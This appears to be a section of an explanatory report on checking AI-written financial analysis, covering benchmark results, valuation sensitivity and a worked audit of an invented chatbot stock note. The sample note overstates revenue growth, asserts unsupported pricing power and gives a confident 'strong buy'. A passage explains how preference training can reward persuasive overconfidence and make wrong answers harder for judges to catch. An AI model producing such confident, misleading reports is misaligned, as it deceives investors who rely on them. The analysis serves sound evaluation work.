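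Some errors were contradictions within a report. One report gave revenue growth as 8% a year from 2022 to 2029, but its table showed revenue rising from $128.7 billion to $250 billion, which is about 10% a year ((250 ÷ 128.7)^(1/7) ≈ 1.10). Another report based its valuation on operating margins of 32% to 34% but forecast margins above 35% for 2028 and 2029. Checking filings could not reveal these errors, because the figures are forecasts. A program can find them by recalculating each stated growth rate and margin from the report's tables.

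The analysts' reports had few citations, so Haque and colleagues had GPT-5.2 search the web for evidence instead. It found support for 76% of Firm A's claims and marked 5% as errors, though some of those were rounding differences or conflicts between sources. Because the method was different, the 76% can't be compared with the agents' scores.

### Data checks and insight as separate skills

A single score for a whole report can't show whether a model is bad at checking figures or bad at interpreting them. *FinReasoning* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests these abilities separately with 4,800 tasks in Chinese, divided into three groups. In the first, the model finds and corrects errors planted in long financial texts. In the second, it uses a database of Chinese share data to verify statements, calculate indicators and apply rules. In the third, it analyses an event, and two judge models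 score the analysis for qualities such as causal reasoning, factual detail and balance.

| Model | Correcting errors | Checking data | Insight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 58.2 | 74.2 | 91.6 |
| GPT-5 | 64.4 | 76.5 | 86.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.0 | 39.1 | 85.6 |
| Fin-R1 | 22.8 | 48.2 | 73.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.0 | 70.3 | 37.7 |
| Average of 19 models | 44.8 | 62.1 | 72.5 |

The averages don't prove that insight is easier than checking data, because the three columns use different scoring methods. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues treat the judges' scores as a way to rank models, not as a measure of absolute quality. The differences in rank are more informative. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 scored almost the same on insight, but DeepSeek-R1 scored barely half as much as GPT-5 on data. In simple verification tasks, DeepSeek-R1 returned answers in the correct format but usually retrieved the wrong content.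 Fin-R1, a model trained for finance, wrote moderately good analysis but was poor at finding errors.

Models were also better at explaining errors than at correcting them, with a gap of 24 points for logical errors. A model can therefore explain well what is wrong with a report and still get the revision wrong.

### What the 57% error rate for consumer questions means

In September 2026, news reports said that chatbots answer most questions about personal finance wrongly. The claim comes from *Artificial Authority* (2026), a study by Saturn, a British company that sells AI software to financial advisers. Saturn asked 18 models 121 questions on subjects such as pensions, tax, debt and savings, and reports that the models made mistakes 57% of the time.

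*AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports that an answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. Under such a strict rule, a model can fail most answers while getting most of the individual items right. If an answer needs eight items and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it passes only 43% of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43).

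Randall attributes 37.1% of the failures to general incompleteness and another 18.4% to a missing figure, limit or deadline, which together come to about 32 of every 100 answers. Invented rules accounted for 6.1% of failures and outdated guidance for 2.3%, or about five of every 100 answers. Many of the answers counted as "wrong" in the headline therefore left something out. An omission can still be costly, as when a chatbot describes a tax allowance correctly but doesn't mention the deadline for claiming it.

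The models passed 54% of the time on the easiest questions and 12% on the hardest, which combined several tax rules with exact figures. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%. The best model, Claude Opus 5, passed 61% of the time. Wrong answers had the same authoritative tone as right ones. Saturn has a commercial interest in the result because its customers compete with free chatbots. The strict standard also makes the result look worse than a count of false statements would.

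A study described by MIT Sloan measured the quality of advice instead. Its researchers modeled how people's income, work, investments and taxes typically change over a lifetime, and used this to define good decisions. They then had 1,000 adults write their own requests to GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 or Gemini. The advice was broadly sensible on saving and on investing in diversified funds, but weaker on adjusting to unemployment and rebalancing a portfolio. The two studies' findings are compatible, because a chatbot can recommend a reasonable savings plan and still leave out a contribution limit.

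### Why correct figures don't establish an investment thesis

An investment thesis is the argument for buying or selling. A typical one consists of four claims: a company's revenue has risen, a new product caused the rise, the growth will continue, and the share price is too low given that growth. An analyst can settle the first claim with XBRL data. The second needs evidence of cause, the third is a forecast, and the fourth depends on a valuation. Verifying more revenue figures doesn't make the other three claims more likely to be true.

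The valuation can change a great deal while every reported figure stays the same. Analysts commonly estimate what a share is worth from the cash it will generate in future. If that cash grows at a constant rate forever,

value = next year's cash flow ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

The discount rate is the annual return that investors require. With a cash flow of $10 per share, a discount rate of 8% and growth of 3%, the share is worth $10 ÷ (0.08 − 0.03) = $200. With growth of 4% it is worth $250, and with 2% about $167. If the share costs $210, it looks expensive at an assumed growth rate of 3% and cheap at 4%. The growth rate can't be looked up in a company filing because it covers the next several decades.

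Professional reports often give a range of valuations. Haque and colleagues quote one in which analysts valued a company at $175 a share if regulators damaged its search business and at $266 if it kept its dominance. The AI report they compared it with gave a single target of $210, and they found that AI reports consistently gave one number without a meaningful range. A reader who disagrees with the analysts about the regulators can adjust the valuation accordingly, but the single target gives no basis for such an adjustment.

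A report can also mislead by omitting facts such as rising debt or falling cash flow, even when every figure in it is correct and its precision is 100%. The checker should therefore look for the strongest figures against the thesis as well as verify those in its favor, and should list assumptions separately from reported facts. A recommendation that depends on an assumption with weak evidence deserves no more confidence than the assumption does.

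### How rewards for persuasive reports favor confident wording

Developers can train a model on ratings of its reports, but raters have to score a report long before anyone knows whether its recommendation was right. Suppose two reports use the same evidence, which indicates that a company has a 60% chance of meeting its profit forecast. One says the company "will" meet the forecast, and the other says it "may well" do so. If raters find the first report more persuasive, training will favor "will".

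Scoring forecasts against outcomes, by contrast, penalizes exaggerated confidence, but only once the results are known. Suppose the evidence supports a 60% probability. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a model that states 60% has an expected score of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. A model that states 95% on the same evidence has an expected score of 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.95² ≈ 0.36.

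None of these finance studies trained a model on persuasiveness, so the effect of such training on investment reports is an inference, based partly on a test outside finance. *Justified or Just Convincing?* found that judge models caught fewer of Tulu 3.1 8B's wrong answers to grade-school math problems after the model had been trained on people's preferences. The comparison of professional and AI reports is another reason for concern, because the best-rated agent was not the best supported and the best-rated analysts had the worst six-month calls.

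Scoring rules can reduce the incentive to sound confident. The quality rubric in *Deep FinResearch Bench* gives credit for discussing uncertainty and counterarguments, so a confident report that ignores them should lose points. One of the benchmark's measures of recommendations also rewards caution. The penalty for a wrong "buy" or "sell" is the full size of the share's movement relative to the market. The penalty for a "hold" is about a third of that movement, or zero if the movement was 5% or less. For larger movements of equal size in either direction, a "buy" has a lower expected penalty than a "hold" only if it is more than about 67% likely to be right.

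A developer can also have unsupported claims corrected or removed before raters score the writing, so that a high style score can't make up for them.

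## A financial note checked step by step

One short example shows how the steps fit together. Northgate Tools is an invented company, and the note and all its figures are invented too. Suppose a chatbot wrote this for a user who was thinking of buying the shares:

```
# Northgate Tools: STRONG BUY

Revenue **surged 12%** to $412 million in 2025, **clearly**
showing pricing power. [press release]

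|              | 2024  | 2025  |
|--------------|-------|-------|
| Gross margin | 36.1% | 37.4% |

- Net debt fell to 1.8 times EBITDA
- Margins will **certainly** pass 40% by 2027
```

The checker has two documents. The linked press release gives the $412 million and none of the note's other figures. The company's annual filing gives more:

| $ million | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 380 | 412 |
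| Gross profit (revenue minus the cost of the goods sold) | 137.2 | 154.1 |
| Net debt (borrowing minus cash) | 96 | 90 |
| EBITDA | 48 | 50 |

The filing also reports that sales volumes rose 7.0% and prices 1.3%. Real US filings often contain this breakdown, because the SEC's *Subpart 229.300 — Financial Information* requires companies to describe how much of a material change in revenue is due to prices, volumes or new products.

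### From the note to seven claims

Once the checker has removed the formatting and stored the link with the sentence it follows, the note splits into seven checkable claims, with inferred details in brackets:

1. Northgate Tools' revenue was $412 million in 2025.
2. Northgate Tools' revenue rose 12% [from 2024] to 2025.
3. The rise in Northgate Tools' revenue in 2025 shows that the company has pricing power.
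4. Northgate Tools' gross margin was 36.1% in 2024.
5. Northgate Tools' gross margin was 37.4% in 2025.
6. Northgate Tools' net debt was 1.8 times EBITDA [in 2025].
7. Northgate Tools' net debt fell relative to EBITDA [from 2024 to 2025].

The last two come from one slightly ambiguous bullet. "Net debt fell to 1.8 times EBITDA" could mean that the ratio fell or that the debt itself did. The filing confirms both, so either reading is accurate here.

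The checker sets two statements aside. One is "strong buy", which gets no verdict because it is advice. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) treats such judgments the same way. It labels every claim in an AI-written memo on the retailer Home Depot, and the label for the memo's overall view, "constructive", is "not applicable".

The other claim is a forecast that margins will "certainly" pass 40% by 2027. The checker records it with its date and leaves it out of the score.

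### The calculations

Claim 1 needs no arithmetic, because the filing gives the same figure. The others use the filing's figures in $ millions:

revenue growth = (412 − 380) ÷ 380 = 32 ÷ 380 = 8.4%

gross margin in 2024 = 137.2 ÷ 380 = 36.1%

gross margin in 2025 = 154.1 ÷ 412 = 37.4%

net debt ÷ EBITDA in 2024 = 96 ÷ 48 = 2.0

net debt ÷ EBITDA in 2025 = 90 ÷ 50 = 1.8

The margins and debt figures are right, but the growth rate is wrong by more than rounding can explain. Under Hall and colleagues' rule, a percentage given to one decimal place must be within 0.05 percentage points of the calculated value. Both margins pass, with calculated values of 36.105% and 37.403%. Applied to a whole-number percentage, the same rule allows a difference of half a point, but the stated growth rate of 12% is 3.6 points too high.

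The 12% may be a real figure with the wrong label. Gross profit rose by (154.1 − 137.2) ÷ 137.2 = 12.3%, so the chatbot could have reported the growth in gross profit as growth in revenue. We can't confirm that from the note, but such mistakes are common. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) asked three AI agents about company filings and checked separately whether each number matched its source and whether it referred to the right company, measure, period and unit. In between 68% and 82% of the agents' failing claims, the number matched its source but referred to the wrong company, measure, period or unit. For example, GPT-6 Astra said the Point72 investment group held 256 shares in a company, but that was the holding of just one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares.

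Arithmetic mistakes seem to be much rarer than mistakes with evidence. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 190 wrong answers by financial agents by earliest cause. The model attributed 145 to missing, wrong or unsupported evidence, and only two to arithmetic, signs or broken accounting identities. Nobody checked these labels by hand, but the gap is very large.

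A program should do the arithmetic once the checker has chosen the inputs. Asking a language model to find mistakes in the accounts is much less reliable. Panda (2026), in *FinVerBench*, gave models a checklist and a set of financial statements, some with planted errors. In nine of fourteen test runs, the models reported errors in 95% to 100% of the statements that had none. One model raised no false alarms and found every error in the unrounded figures, but it found only 79% of them when the figures were rounded as in a real report.

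### Why pricing power lacks sufficient evidence

Pricing power is the ability to raise prices without losing many customers. The filing's breakdown bears on this claim, and it accounts for the whole rise in revenue:

1.070 × 1.013 = 1.084, a rise of 8.4%

At 2024 prices, the extra volume would have added $380 million × 0.07 = $26.6 million. The remaining $5.4 million of the $32 million increase, about a sixth, came from higher prices. Revenue growth that comes mostly from selling more tools doesn't show that the company can charge more for them.

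The higher gross margin isn't conclusive either, because it came partly from lower unit costs. The cost of goods sold rose 6.2%, from $242.8 million to $257.9 million, while volumes rose 7.0%, so the cost per unit fell by about 0.7%. If only prices had changed, the margin would have been 36.9%. Higher prices therefore explain about 0.8 percentage points of the 1.3-point increase, and lower unit costs explain the other 0.5, assuming the company sold the same mix of products in both years.

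None of this refutes the claim. Northgate Tools raised its prices slightly and still sold more, as a company with pricing power might. But demand for tools may have been strong everywhere, and if competitors raised their prices by 4%, a rise of 1.3% would look more like weakness. The verdict is insufficient evidence until the checker has competitors' prices and some record of how customers responded to earlier increases.

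Luo and colleagues similarly require causal explanations to have explicit support in the sources. Without such a rule, a correct figure can make the conclusion next to it look proven. Guan and colleagues describe an agent that correctly reported that 43.3% of Apple's lease obligations fell due after more than five years, but then called this the majority and concluded that the schedule "minimizes near-term liquidity pressure".

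### Verdicts, citation and wording together

The table puts the results side by side.

| Statement | Verdict | Does the note's citation support it? | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Revenue was $412 million | Supported | Yes | Plain |
| 2. Revenue rose 12% | Refuted (8.4%) | No, the release gives no growth rate | "Surged" |
| 3. The rise shows pricing power | Insufficient evidence | No | "Clearly" |
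| 4. Gross margin was 36.1% in 2024 | Supported | No citation | Plain |
| 5. Gross margin was 37.4% in 2025 | Supported | No citation | Plain |
| 6. Net debt was 1.8 times EBITDA | Supported | No citation | Plain |
| 7. Net debt fell relative to EBITDA | Supported | No citation | Plain |
| Margins will pass 40% by 2027 | None (forecast) | No citation | "Certainly" |
| The shares are a strong buy | None (recommendation) | No citation | "Strong" |

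Five of the seven claims are supported, so precision is 5/7, or 71%. The citation supports only one of the three claims in the sentence it follows. A reader who clicks the link will find the $412 million and may well assume that the release confirms the rest of the sentence too. The four claims about margins and debt are correct, but the note gives the reader no way to check them.

Every supported claim is worded plainly. The emphatic words all appear in statements that are refuted, lack sufficient evidence or can't be checked yet. "Surged" exaggerates the size of the rise, "strong" describes the advice, and "clearly" and "certainly" express confidence, but they all have a similar effect on a reader. Someone who judged this note by its tone would rely on the unsupported claims.

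The word "certainly" is hard to justify even on the note's own figures. Gross margin rose by 1.3 points in 2025. Two more years at that pace would take it from 37.4% to 40.0% (39.998% before rounding), so it would not quite pass 40%.

The score of 71% also makes the note look more useful than it is. The two failed claims are its main argument for buying, and the remaining claims describe a company with moderate growth, a slightly better margin and a little less debt.

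Luo and colleagues studied 1,440 real memos that four AI agents wrote from official company documents, under instructions not to include ratings or price targets. Official documents refuted only 1.2% to 1.8% of the claims, depending on the agent, compared with one in seven in this note. But each memo made about 50 to 60 claims, so 37% to 41% of the memos contained at least one refuted claim.

The errors also tended to occur together. The agent Codex made an average of 63 claims per memo, and 1.77% of them were refuted. If its errors had been independent, about 1 − 0.9823⁶³ = 68% of its memos would have contained at least one. Only 37% did, and those memos averaged three errors each. A checker who finds the wrong growth rate therefore has good reason to check the rest of the note more carefully.

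### The rewritten note

The simplest repair is to change only the claims that failed the check. Guo and colleagues designed their system to do this, and it rewrites a whole answer only when three or more claims need replacing. In the Northgate Tools note, this approach would correct the growth rate and the remark about pricing power but leave "certainly" and "strong buy" in place, because neither received a verdict.

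Professional standards cover those two. The CFA Institute's *Standard V(B) Communication with Clients and Prospective Clients* (2024) requires investment professionals to separate opinion from fact. One of its examples is an analyst who estimates a mine's reserves from drilling samples and then recommends a "strong buy" based on "the fact that the company has 500,000 ounces of gold". The analyst breaks the rule because the 500,000 ounces are an estimate.

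The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/958* (2016) requires anyone producing an investment recommendation to label forecasts as forecasts and give the main assumptions behind them. Professional analysts must also explain what "buy" means and how long the investment should last, and include a risk warning that shows how the result depends on the assumptions.

A version that matches the evidence could read:

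> Northgate Tools' revenue rose 8.4% in 2025, from $380 million to $412 million. Most of the increase came from volumes, which rose 7.0%, while prices rose 1.3%. These figures don't establish whether the company has pricing power. Gross margin rose from 36.1% to 37.4%, and net debt fell from 2.0 to 1.8 times EBITDA. The reported figures, including EBITDA, come from the company's annual filing for 2025. If gross margin keeps rising by 1.3 percentage points a year, it will be about 40.0% in 2027. At half that pace, it will be 38.7%. One year's increase is weak evidence for either projection. This note makes no recommendation because it does not estimate what the shares are worth.

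The checker shouldn't replace "strong buy" with "hold", because that would be a new recommendation with no more support than the first. An analyst who wants to restore the original rating would need to add a share price, a valuation and a time period. If the user has already read the first version, the corrected version should come with a list of corrections, starting with the change from 12% to 8.4%.

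### Judgments another checker might dispute

The refutation of the 12% figure is the safest verdict, because the filing gives revenue for both years and the note doesn't mention any other measure of growth. Refutations are still worth a second look, since people who reviewed 200 of them from Luo and colleagues' automated checker confirmed 188. Most of the disagreements concerned the reporting period, the definition of a measure, or evidence that was relevant but didn't directly contradict the claim.

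The claim about pricing power is more open to argument. One checker might call it refuted, since prices account for so little of the growth, which leaves precision at 5/7. Another might treat it as an opinion and remove it from the list, which raises precision to 5/6, or 83%.

Other ways of counting the claims in the same note move the score in the opposite direction. A checker who kept the forecast and marked it "insufficient evidence" would get 5/8, or 63%. Luo and colleagues count a table row as one claim, which here would merge the two margins and give 4/6, or 67%.

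The verdicts on debt depend on how the company calculated EBITDA. The SEC's *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2021), guidance on measures outside standard US accounting rules, warns that excluding normal, recurring cash operating expenses could make such a measure misleading.

Suppose Northgate Tools had excluded $5 million of recurring restructuring costs from its expenses when it calculated EBITDA for 2025, and had no such costs in 2024. A stricter checker would subtract them, which gives 90 ÷ 45 = 2.0, the same ratio as the year before. Claims 6 and 7 would then be refuted, and precision would drop to 3/7.
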